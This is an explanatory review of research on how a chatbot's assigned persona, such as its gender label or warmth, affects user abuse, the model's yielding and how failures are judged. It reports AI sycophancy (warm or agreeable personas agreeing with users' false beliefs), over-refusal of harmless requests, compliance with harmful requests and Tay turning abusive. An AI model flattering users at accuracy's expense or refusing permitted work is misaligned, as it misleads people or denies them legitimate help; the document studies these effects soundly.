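# How an AI system's assigned persona affects attempts to manipulate it, how easily it yields, and how its failures are judged

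## What an assigned persona is and what the studies measure

A persona is the character that a chatbot or voice assistant presents to the people who use it. It can come from a name, a voice, a picture, written instructions or special training. Amazon's Alexa has a woman's name and a female-sounding voice. Replika and Character.ai offer companion bots designed for friendship and romance. Microsoft gave its Twitter chatbot Tay the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24, as Neff and Nagy recount in *Talking to Bots* (2016). Tay turned abusive and went offline after a day in 2016. All of these are conversational agents, meaning systems that people talk or type to.

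Designers usually choose a persona to make a system pleasant or easy to use, but the choice may also affect how the system fails. Users may try different manipulation tactics on a playful teenager than on a formal clerk, the system may yield more or less easily under pressure, and people may judge its failures differently depending on the persona. A single study rarely covers all three effects, and what it can show depends heavily on how the researchers assigned the persona.

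### Surface cues, persona prompts and training

Surface cues are the parts of a character that a user sees or hears, such as its name, voice, picture or gender label. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, listed the cues of three popular voice assistants. Alexa came only with a female-sounding voice. Google Assistant had a neutral name and a female voice by default. Siri has a Scandinavian woman's name, and its default voice was female in 17 of 21 languages until Apple announced in 2021 that users would choose for themselves. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, used only a line of text and an icon to tell 402 players of an online game that their partner was a human or an AI bot, and that it was male, female, non-binary or of no gender.

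A persona prompt tells a language model which character to play. Developers usually place it in the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation and that users normally do not see. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 persona prompts of 50 to 100 words each, with characters ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 small open models.

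Training has a deeper effect because it changes the model's parameters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had a model rewrite each in warmer words with the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's words lead users to infer good intentions. They distinguish warmth training from role-play because the trained model still presents itself as an AI assistant and only its manner changes.

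Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version of the character training that AI companies use on their own assistants. They described each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers then trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own plain ones. The smaller model then wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

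A finding about one method of assigning a persona does not carry over to the others. A new voice or label does not change the software, so an experiment that varies only the label can show how people behave but not how easily the model yields. If the developer also writes the new name into the system prompt, the name acts as a persona prompt too, and both the user and the model may respond to it. A hidden prompt has the opposite limitation, because users see the persona only through the model's replies.

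Prompts and training also have different effects, even when they aim at the same character. Maiya and colleagues added instructions, such as to ignore role-play and answer naturally, and then checked whether software could still tell which of the 11 characters had written the reply. Prompted models often fell back into the ordinary helpful-assistant manner, while trained ones held their character better on average. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their models warmth instructions in a system prompt and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy than training had caused. Still, one model lost up to 14 percentage points when users stated a wrong belief.

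The method of assigning a persona can also have an effect separate from that of the character it conveys. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares a short personality description, the same description with five sample dialogues, and activation steering, a laboratory technique that pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Neutral sample dialogues with no persona lowered one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 3.3% to 2.8%. The change is small, but an experimenter who looked only at the version with dialogues could have attributed it to the persona.

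### "Computers are social actors"

The main reason to expect people to respond to surface cues is a series of experiments from the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed them in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", without meaning to and while knowing that the computer is not a person. Researchers call this finding "computers are social actors". In one of the experiments, which Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) describe in *Building a Stronger CASA*, people rated a female-voiced machine more expert on love and relationships and a male-voiced one more knowledgeable about computers. The proposed explanation is that enough humanlike cues trigger a social script, a remembered routine for a familiar kind of encounter, before people consider whether it fits.

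The way people talk about assistants is consistent with this. Amazon denies that Alexa has a gender identity, and Apple tells developers not to call Siri "she". But Abercrombie and colleagues found in about 39,000 reviews and forum posts that "she" and "her" made up 70% to 77% of the pronouns for Alexa and 81% for Siri. Most pronouns for Google Assistant, which has a neutral name, were "it". Pronouns are only a habit of speech, though, and people who call Alexa "her" don't necessarily treat it as they would a woman.

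The founding experiment, however, did not replicate in a larger study. In 1994 a desktop computer tutored Stanford students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated it on the same machine and gave it 5.6 on average, while ten others rated it on an identical machine next door and gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

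In a randomised comparison like this one, chance decides who gets which version, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version. Researchers often report the size of the difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large; Heyselaar's d was −0.03.

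Heyselaar suspects that people are polite to machines only while the machines are new. She also raises the possibility that participants now assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both computers. Either way, we can learn little about personas from the experiment, because its computer had no name, voice or face and never used the word "I". People may still be polite to a talking assistant even if they no longer are to a plain desktop computer.

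Other researchers would revise the theory rather than drop it. Gambino and colleagues argue that people have developed scripts for dealing with machines, which may differ from those they use with each other. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments mostly used single sessions with fixed-rule computers, whereas current chatbots remember and adapt. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a study of humanlike chatbot style and reproduced some of the results, generally with smaller effects. It seems fair to assume that cues still have some effect, but unsafe to rely on estimates of its size from the 1990s.

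### Measuring attempts, yielding and judgement

An attempt is anything a user does to abuse, exploit or manipulate the system, successful or not. The simplest measure is a count of abusive messages. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser had eight gender-studies students grade messages that real users had sent to three conversational agents. The scale ran from +1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (overt incitement to hatred or violence). About 20% of the grades were between −1 and −3.

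That figure is not a rate of abuse per conversation, because each message received at least three grades, and for two of the agents the researchers picked conversations partly by searching for profanities and hate terms. For the third, a bot that sells carbon offsets, they graded every conversation, and 6.7% of the grades marked a message as abusive. The graders agreed more on whether a message was abusive than on how severe it was (0.69 against 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

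Economic games offer a more controlled measure. Bazazi and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains most by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The researchers also asked players what they expected their partner to do. A player who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, whereas a player who expects defection may simply not trust the partner.

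Players cooperated about equally often with humans (52%) and with AI (49%), but exploitation accounted for 40.6% of defections against AI and 29.5% of those against humans. That is roughly 21% of all choices with AI and 14% with humans. The game measures willingness to take advantage of a partner, but players don't have to persuade a chatbot to do anything.

A system yields when it does or says what the user was pressing for and its designers did not want. To measure this for harmful requests, researchers send a model a fixed list of them and count how often it complies. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses three standard tests of this kind, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. A model that refused everything would look perfect on this count, so careful testers also count false refusals, in which the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, such as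 a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, is a different kind of yielding, and researchers measure it in at least two ways. Shah and colleagues had a user state an opinion and ask "Don't you agree?", then scored the reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. Many such opinions have no correct answer, so the score measures agreement more than error. Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong belief to a factual question, such as that the capital of France is London, and counted wrong answers. On these questions, the error rate of their warm models was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals, but the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. A persona can evidently make a model more sycophantic without making it more likely to comply with harmful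 requests.

Judgement means how people evaluate the system's conduct. Researchers usually ask for ratings of competence, often alongside warmth. Heyselaar's participants rated from 1 to 9 how well adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair" fitted, and the analysis merged all 21 ratings into one score. A merged score could hide a persona's effect, since a chatty character might gain in warmth what it loses in competence. Researchers measure blame by asking how far the system, the user or the company is responsible for a failure. A clean test of ratings or blame changes only the persona and keeps the failure identical, word for word.

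### Failures per 1,000 conversations

Attempts and yielding combine in a simple product:

failures per 1,000 conversations = attempts per 1,000 conversations × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a company tests two personas. The numbers here are invented.

| | Attempts per 1,000 | Share that succeed | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 8 | 5% | 0.40 |
| Persona B | 12 | 3% | 0.36 |

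Users attack persona B 50% more often than persona A, but B still fails less often. It would keep that advantage as long as fewer than 3.3% of the attempts on it succeeded. A researcher who counted only abuse would recommend A, while one who ran only a benchmark would recommend B without knowing how small the margin was.

How observers judge failures is not part of the product, but it can reverse the decision. If observers thought each of B's failures was a quarter worse than each of A's, B's 0.36 would count as 0.45, and the company might prefer A instead.

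The two factors are not fully independent, because a persona may change the kind of attempt as well as the number. If B attracts mostly clumsy insults and A mostly skilled manipulation, B's lower share partly reflects attempts that are easier to resist, and the two might score the same on a benchmark with identical requests. The product also leaves out people who sincerely hold a false belief and want it confirmed. A sycophantic system fails these people too, although they are not trying to manipulate it.

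### What the persona is compared with

Much of the evidence on prompted personas is correlational. A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Shah and colleagues tested, a character's agreeableness correlated strongly with its sycophancy (r = 0.87), and the more agreeable half of the characters was much more sycophantic than the other half (d = 1.12).

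The same model's average sycophancy score was 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 without one. A developer who replaced the plain assistant with a typical character from this set would have made the model much less sycophantic, although agreeable characters were more sycophantic than disagreeable ones. The effect size for that difference (d = 1.12) is large partly because the characters' scores vary so little; the difference itself is less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing characters with one another can help a developer choose between personas, but deciding whether to use a persona at all requires a comparison with the same model without one.

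Bazazi and colleagues included human partners with the same gender labels as a baseline, to distinguish bias against a female-labelled bot from bias against women. In *ConvAbuse*, any difference in abuse between the agents could come from their tasks or their personas, because one was a spoken social chatbot, one sold carbon offsets and one imitated a psychotherapist.

Training a model to adopt a persona might do damage whatever persona it teaches. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' errors, though the researchers grant that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

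## Four views of what a persona changes

Researchers differ on what a persona changes. The user view is that it mainly changes how people treat the system, while the system view is that it changes how the system itself behaves. The minor-factor view is that a persona matters little compared with the choice of model, the model's safeguards and where it is released. The audience view, which goes back to the chatbots of the 1960s and 1970s, is that a persona mainly changes what people expect, and so what they count as a failure and whom they blame for it.

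### The user view: people bring their habits with them

People bring habits from dealing with other people into conversations with chatbots. In *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) argue that an agent's apparent gender creates expectations that bring stereotypes into the conversation and make users less inhibited. They think this affects how users talk more than what they talk about. A user might discuss the same topics with a male and a female bot but make more sexual remarks to the female one and treat it with more contempt. A company that reviewed only conversation topics would miss this difference.

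Bazazi and colleagues make a similar argument about cooperation. Giving a bot a gender may lead people to treat it more like a person, which could make them more willing to cooperate with it, but they may also apply their biases about men and women to it. In the LMU Munich news release *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), Karpus calls this a dilemma for designers, because the humanlike features that encourage cooperation also risk reinforcing bias. Bazazi and colleagues also worry that people who get used to exploiting a female-labelled bot may carry the habit into their dealings with women.

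The user view can hold even if people don't treat female-labelled agents worse in every respect. Players in Bazazi and colleagues' game cooperated most with partners labelled female. But when players defected against these partners, they were more likely to be exploiting cooperation they expected than when they defected against partners labelled male.

The same reasoning would apply to youth and playfulness. Adults tease and test teenagers in ways they would not try on a bank clerk, and people may feel freer to provoke a bot that jokes and offers games. Tay, which invited users to play games and send it selfies, had both traits.

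### The system view: conduct comes with the character

A language model learns from human writing, in which tone and conduct tend to go together. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore expected that training a model to sound warm would also make it somewhat more accommodating. They suggest that the effect may also arise because developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and raters may reward warmth over correctness. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, grant that friendliness "might seem like a cosmetic change" but argue that making a model both warm and accurate takes deliberate effort.

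Shah and colleagues apply the idea to personality. Psychologists describe highly agreeable people as avoiding conflict, putting harmony first and readily giving up their own positions. In a chatbot, this behavior would amount to sycophancy. Shah and colleagues argue that models playing agreeable characters "inherit these tendencies". If so, an agreeable persona could make a model sycophantic even if its instructions never mention agreeing with the user.

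The ordinary AI assistant is itself a character, which weakens the objection that a persona is superficial and leaves the underlying system unchanged. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created this character in 2022. The company first trained a model on example chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies and trained it further on the rankings. If a model learned its usual good conduct as part of one character, it may well lose some of that conduct when it plays another.

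A persona could also make a system harder to sway. A model playing a stubborn critic should yield less than one playing a polite assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that any detailed character may help a model hold its position, which would explain why most of their models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one. Ibrahim and colleagues do not think that warmth must always make a model less accurate, and they propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

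### The minor-factor view: the model and the setting matter more

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared several possible causes of false refusals. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Personas generally mattered less in newer, more capable models. The researchers conclude that persona effects "have been overestimated". They argue that a model's safety training largely determines what it refuses, whichever persona the prompt mentions.

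Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think that earlier studies of personas might have found very different results with other models or tasks. A researcher who tests one model on one task can easily mistake a quirk of that model or task for an effect of the persona.

Although persona prompts ranked third, they still increased false refusals in many of the models. The prompts asked how a certain kind of person would classify a text, so the model never had to speak as that person. A persona that a model adopts for a whole conversation might matter more.

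Some critics reasoned similarly about Tay's public failure. Neff and Nagy quote Sinders, who called it a design flaw that people could teach the bot to be racist. The reporter Chiel faulted Microsoft for putting an easily abused bot on a service with a massive harassment problem. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce used similar code and was also playful and capricious, yet it did not turn abusive, which suggests that a playful character was not enough to cause Tay's abusive behaviour. Neff and Nagy themselves attribute Tay's behaviour to the software, its users and the setting together.

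### The audience view: ELIZA and PARRY

If someone mentions a boat trip, the reply "Tell me about boats" would sound incompetent from a travel agent but like a considered question from a therapist. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, relied on this difference when he wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s.

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that searched each typed message for keywords. Each keyword had templates for taking a sentence apart and reassembling it. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the word between them and returned "What makes you think I hate you?", without needing any information about hatred. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something the user had typed earlier. A separate script held the templates, so the same program could play other parts. The best-known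 script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly answers patients' statements with questions.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, explained that he chose the role of a psychiatrist because therapy is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, and that it maintains the patient's sense of being understood whether or not the assumption is true.

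He printed a sample conversation that reads smoothly, then pointed out that every reply except the last drew only on the message just before it. Readers had supplied the continuity themselves. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum later told an interviewer much the same story, but with a psychiatrist asking about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) treats this as an after-the-fact account that fits poorly with the 1966 paper's title, which does not describe ELIZA as a simulated therapist. But Weizenbaum was already giving this reason in 1967, when he used the boat example.

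The therapist role could hide ELIZA's lack of knowledge only while users played the patient. Weizenbaum told people to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and never to step out of the part. When users did step out, the replies quickly got worse. So the persona affected both how users judged the answers and what they typed, limiting them to remarks the program could handle.

Weizenbaum thought a puzzling reply could even improve a user's opinion of their conversation partner, because the user would think up a clever reason for it. But if the reasons became too strained, the user's whole image of the partner "may crumble".

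The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford gave their chatbot PARRY the role of a paranoid patient. Neff and Nagy argue that this prepared people for hostile and peculiar replies, which might otherwise have looked like faults in the program. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1975) answered the charge that PARRY was a conjuring trick, in which a few good answers led people to assume it knew a great deal. He partly conceded the point, writing that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient but failed at being a person because it knew too little.

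Colby's figures also show that a paranoid persona did not excuse every failure. Critics had said that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its prepared replies sounded paranoid. When a program picked from these replies at random, psychiatrists rated its "thought disorder" at 5.94 on a scale from 0 to 9. PARRY, which used rules to choose its replies, scored 3.78, and real patients scored 2.99. The psychiatrists evidently expected even a paranoid man's answers to bear on the questions. Raters also noticed when a later version of PARRY misunderstood them, giving it 5.48 out of 9 for understanding language, compared with 7.42 for the patients.

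ELIZA and PARRY make the audience view plausible, but they do not test it directly, because the two programs differed in their replies as well as their roles.

The view also covers blame. Neff and Nagy observe that people credit a chatbot with a personality and a will of its own until it makes a notable mistake, then quickly shift responsibility to others involved, such as its designers or users. A persona might therefore affect who gets the blame as well as how much blame there is.

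### Which views are compatible

The user view is about attempts to manipulate the system, the system view is about how easily it yields, and the audience view is about how its failures are judged, so all three could be true of the same persona. A companion bot that plays a flirtatious young woman might attract more harassment and agree too readily with its users, who might then forgive it more easily. The views conflict only when someone claims that one effect accounts for most of the difference between personas.

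The minor-factor view conflicts with the others over how large a persona's effect is. People who hold it can accept that personas have some effect, and even a large one in poorly protected models. But if a model's safeguards stop nearly every attempt at manipulation, a persona can change little. A small effect may still matter to a company that has already chosen a model and a platform, since the persona may be the only thing it can still choose.

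The effects are also easy to confuse. A grader who knows a reply came from a cheerful teenage persona may mark it more leniently, which makes the system seem to yield less. Hiding the persona's name and picture from graders helps, but the wording can still reveal the persona.

### The questions that divide them

The views differ on four questions. For each view, the table lists one result per question that would count against it. Some of these results would refute the view, while others would show only that it is not the main explanation.

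| Question | Against the user view | Against the system view | Against the minor-factor view | Against the audience view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a persona's cues cause worse treatment? | People treat all labels alike when the replies are identical | Labels alone produce the whole difference in failures between personas | Labels change treatment greatly, whatever the model or platform | People treat two personas differently while expecting the same of both |
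| Does the assigned character alter yielding? | Identical requests reproduce the whole difference in failures | The model yields equally often with every character and with none | Changing the character matters as much as changing the model | Graders who do not know the persona still find more failures with one character |
| Does training differ from prompting? | People notice the character under both methods but treat it no differently from a plain assistant | Training raises yielding equally, whatever character it teaches | Both methods greatly increase yielding even in well-protected models | Readers can't tell the two versions apart, but one gives more wrong answers |
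| Does a humanlike persona soften or sharpen blame? | People blame a humanlike agent exactly as they blame plain software | Blame differs greatly between personas although the replies are identical | The persona affects blame more than the model or platform does | The same mistake brings the same blame under every persona |

Training a character into a model produces, in a sense, a different model. If the trained version yields more, holders of the system view can attribute this to the character, while holders of the minor-factor view can reply that the choice of model matters most. Comparing characters trained into the same model, such as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm and cold versions, avoids this dispute over definitions.

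The audience view risks explaining too much about blame, because its holders could claim either softer or harsher judgements as support. They need to say in advance which they expect. Weizenbaum's account suggests that people will excuse mistakes that fit the role and resent those that break it. Users might forgive a therapist bot for knowing nothing about boats, but be angrier with it than with a plain chatbot if it forgot that their mother had died.

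## Do users treat female-presented systems worse?

In studies of older chatbots, users directed more sexual remarks and swearing at female chatbots than at male ones, but the comparisons were small or poorly matched. In a larger and better-controlled experiment, players of an economic game exploited partners labelled female more often than those labelled male, but also trusted and cooperated with the female-labelled partners more. Whether users treat female-presented systems worse overall therefore depends partly on which behaviours count as worse treatment.

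### Chat logs

Brahnam and De Angeli compared the conversation logs of nine chatbots, four presented as male, four as female and one as a robot. Using a dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms that they compiled for the study, they found that users directed more swear words and more sexual attention, both open and veiled, at the female bots. Users also applied negative stereotypes to them more often.

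With only four bots of each gender, one bot that happened to be irritating or flirtatious could shift the result. Users may also choose a bot to suit their intentions. Someone who wants to harass a woman will probably start a conversation with a female bot, which raises that bot's count of abusive messages even if no user would have treated a male bot any better.

The kinds of users a system attracts can greatly affect how much abuse it receives. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, mostly from a site where people test and compare chatbots. A moderation tool flagged harassing or hateful user messages in 0.54% of conversations with one model and 7.21% with another, a thirteenfold difference. Much of the difference was already present in users' first messages, before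 the model had replied. Even after the researchers removed duplicate openings, the rate for first messages varied fifteenfold between models, compared with about sevenfold for later messages. They conclude that the differences came mostly from the users each model attracted.

They did not compare genders, and the tool also flags requests for hateful text that insult nobody in the conversation. But if selection alone can produce gaps this large, a difference between male and female bots' logs is weak evidence that the same person would treat the two differently.

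Cercas Curry and colleagues collected 6,837 examples from three systems whose gender cues differed. Alana, a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa, had a female name and voice. A version of ELIZA had a female-sounding name but no voice, and CarbonBot, which sold carbon offsets, had no gender markers. Overall, sexual harassment accounted for about 40% of the abuse, sexism for 19% and attacks on intelligence for 12%. Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two, which received more insults to their intelligence and more general abuse.

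The researchers suggest that a female name alone may not evoke strong stereotypes. But Alana and ELIZA differed in much more than voice. People in the United States spoke to Alana in 2017 and 2018, whereas ELIZA's users typed on a Slovenian research institute's website between 2002 and 2007. People messaged CarbonBot on Facebook Messenger in 2019 and 2020. People may say things to a smart speaker at home that they would not type on a website, and how people talk online changed a good deal over those years.

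The statistical tests also seem to compare what share of the abuse was sexual or sexist, not how much abuse each system received. Their sample sizes, 2,505 and 3,914, are close to the number of abusive grades for each pair of systems (about 2,470 and 3,880). The tests also overstate the certainty of the result, because at least three people graded each message and the same user could send many messages. The researchers deliberately searched for abusive conversations with Alana and ELIZA, so the data cannot show whether users abused one more often than the other.

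### A classroom experiment

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by giving the same program different appearances. Silvervarg, Raukola and colleagues (2012) did this in *The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs*. (ECAs are embodied conversational agents, or chatbots with a visible body.) In an educational maths game, pupils chatted with an agent that looked like a girl, a boy or a child of unclear gender. They abused the girl most, the androgynous agent less and the boy least.

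Three versions of the agent allow three comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a seemingly meaningful difference by chance. The result of a single experiment like this is therefore tentative until others repeat it.

### Exploitation and distrust in a game

In Bazazi and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, players never talked to their partners and saw only a label. The 402 participants, all in the UK, played for money. If both players cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 30 each. A player who defected against a cooperating partner got 100.

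The researchers asked players in every round to predict their partner's choice. This let them distinguish exploitation, in which a player defects while expecting the partner to cooperate, from other defections. When players defected and expected their partner to defect too, the researchers usually interpreted this as distrust, although a selfish player might make the same choice.

Each person played ten rounds with ten different partners. The first two partners were labelled only as a human and a bot. The other eight, in random order, were a human and an AI version of each of the four gender labels. None of the partners were real, and the software chose all their moves at random, so any average difference between the eight must come from the labels.

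Players cooperated with female-labelled partners in 58.6% of choices and with male-labelled ones in 39.7%. They therefore defected against female-labelled partners in 41.4% of choices, and 48.6% of those defections were exploitation. Multiplying the two gives the share of all choices in which players exploited a female-labelled partner:

0.414 × 0.486 ≈ 0.201, or about 20%

The same calculation for male-labelled partners gives about 11%. The figures below, taken from the experiment's counts, combine human and AI partners and show how often players expected cooperation and how often they defected anyway.

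| Partner's label | Player expected cooperation | Player defected despite expecting cooperation | Exploitation as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73.0% | 27.6% | 20.1% |
| Male | 40.0% | 27.6% | 11.1% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 66.2% | 33.8% | 22.4% |
| No gender | 60.8% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

Players trusted female-labelled partners the most. They also exploited them the most as a share of their defections, which is the measure Bazazi and colleagues report. As a share of all choices, players exploited non-binary partners slightly more.

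The table also suggests that players exploited female-labelled partners more than male-labelled ones because far more players expected a female-labelled partner to cooperate, and so had the chance to exploit one. Among players who expected cooperation, the same share, 27.6%, defected against either label. The difference in expectations fits findings from games between people. *Large losses from little lies* reports that participants in almost all studies that draw attention to gender expect women to be more altruistic than men, although the evidence on whether women are more cooperative is mixed.

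The players may still have been more willing to exploit women. Those who expected cooperation from a male-labelled partner may have been unusually trusting and rarely exploit anyone. If so, the equal percentages could hide a difference in how the same person would treat partners with each label. Some players may also have adjusted their predictions to justify what they had already decided to do.

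The results for AI partners alone are more relevant to how people treat chatbots. The last column of this table is again the defection rate multiplied by the share of defections that were exploitation.

| Partner | Player cooperated | Share of defections that were exploitation | Exploitation as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-labelled AI | 55.0% | 53.6% | 24% |
| Male-labelled AI | 40.3% | 25.0% | 15% |
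| Female-labelled human | 62.2% | 42.8% | 16% |
| Male-labelled human | 39.1% | 11.8% | 7% |

Players exploited AI partners about eight percentage points more than human partners, whether the partner was labelled male or female. They also exploited female-labelled partners about nine points more than male-labelled ones, and this gap was almost the same for AI and human partners.

Both men and women exploited female-labelled AI more often than male-labelled AI. Men exploited female-labelled AI in about 30% of choices and male-labelled AI in about 18%. For women, the figures were about 20% and 13%.

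### How far to trust the game's result

One weakness of the statistical tests is that they pool all choices as if each came from a different person. For the 804 choices involving female-labelled partners, the published margin on the 58.6% cooperation rate is 1.7 percentage points, which is the standard error for 804 independent choices, √(0.586 × 0.414 / 804). But each of the 402 players made two of those choices, one with a human partner and one with an AI. Bazazi and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for these repeated choices.

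Treating each player's repeated choices as independent probably doesn't overturn the main comparison. Every player met both female-labelled and male-labelled partners, so their choices toward each can be compared directly. If generally cooperative people cooperate with both, assuming independence makes the difference between the labels look less certain than it is. The repeated choices matter more for comparisons between male and female players, where the tests count each person several times. They could also distort the share of defections that were exploitation, since people who defect often contribute more to that figure than people who rarely do.

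Some of the very small p-values are also easy to misread. They come from a test of whether players' choices were related to their predictions, not whether players exploited female-labelled AI more than male-labelled AI. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The researchers repeatedly shuffled players' choices and predictions, and found that the real combinations differed from the shuffled ones for every kind of partner, so choices and predictions were related.

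Comparing the female-labelled bot with one that had no gender label would show whether the female label worsens treatment. The published figures allow a rough comparison, because subtracting the eight gender-labelled rounds from the totals for all ten leaves the round with the plain "bot". Players cooperated with the plain bot about 56% of the time and exploited it in about 17% of choices. They cooperated about as often with the female-labelled bot but exploited it more, and they cooperated much less with the male-labelled bot. However, the plain bot always appeared in one of the first two rounds, and players became slightly less cooperative as the game went on, so part of the difference could come from the order.

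The instructions may also have strengthened the effect of the labels. Players read that the bots had learned from watching humans play and had then identified with a gender based on their experience in the game, so a player could reasonably take "female" as a clue to how the bot would behave. A woman's voice on a smart speaker gives no comparable information about how the software works.

All the players were in Britain, and people elsewhere may treat AI differently. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 36% of American participants cooperated with an AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 49% with a human. In Japan, the rates were 41% and 42%. That experiment did not vary the AI's gender, so the size of the gender bias outside Britain remains uncertain.

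### Robots, avatars and other experiments

Experiments with robots and computer-generated faces give mixed results, and most measure opinions rather than behaviour. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 359 people nine avatar faces that looked masculine, feminine or neutral. Participants rated how likeable, capable and warm each face seemed and how willing they would be to interact with it. The avatar's gender alone made no significant difference. Participants' attitudes mattered more, and the effect of hostile sexism on ratings of capability and warmth depended on the face's gender. Some users could therefore react badly to female-presented systems even when average ratings show no significant difference.

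Reina and colleagues also describe an experiment in which changing the gender of the voice of a small robot, NAO, had no significant effect on people's attitudes to it. The experimenters thought NAO may have looked too little like a person to raise expectations about gender. In contrast to the abuse studies, Liu, Sun and colleagues found in *Exploring the Impacts of Human-Robot Gender Match on Users' Perceptions of Robots* that people generally liked female-looking robots better, based on more than 1,100 survey responses about 23 robots.

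These results don't contradict the chat logs. Someone can find a female robot more likeable and still make sexual remarks to it, and an average rating is weak evidence about the small minority who send abuse. Similarly, players in the game both trusted and exploited female-labelled partners more than male-labelled ones.

People may also judge an AI more harshly for disappointing them if it is labelled female, though this is not evidence of abuse. Cui and Yasseri's *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) compared trust in human and AI managers. Among women, trust in a female-labelled AI manager that withheld an award was 3.2 points lower than trust in a male human manager who gave participants the award. Among men, it was 2.4 points lower. For a male-labelled AI manager that withheld the award, the differences were 1.3 points among women and 1.1 among men,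 and neither was statistically significant.

Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents and gender in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* and found that a third of the studies changed an agent's gender without measuring how participants perceived it. If most participants see a supposedly female robot as genderless, a null result is not evidence of how people treat robots they see as female. Seaborn and colleagues warn that without common standards, it is also difficult to compare studies in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many.

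Zeng and colleagues note that the research on gendered abuse of chatbots uses small collections of conversations and predates assistants based on language models. People might treat a capable assistant with more respect than they treated a chatbot from 2012, or they might abuse it more because it seems more like a person.

### The argument over female defaults

UNESCO made the best-known case against female voice assistants in *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), named after a reply Siri once gave to a sexist insult. UNESCO argued that assistants with women's voices lead people to associate women with obedience, because they answer every command, however rude, and don't object to abuse. People who get used to this may come to expect the same from women. UNESCO therefore urged companies to stop making assistants female by default.

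The argument depends on an assistant's responses as well as its voice. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a test in which the journalist Leah Fessler found that four popular assistants with female voices responded passively to verbal abuse. A company could change those responses without changing the voice.

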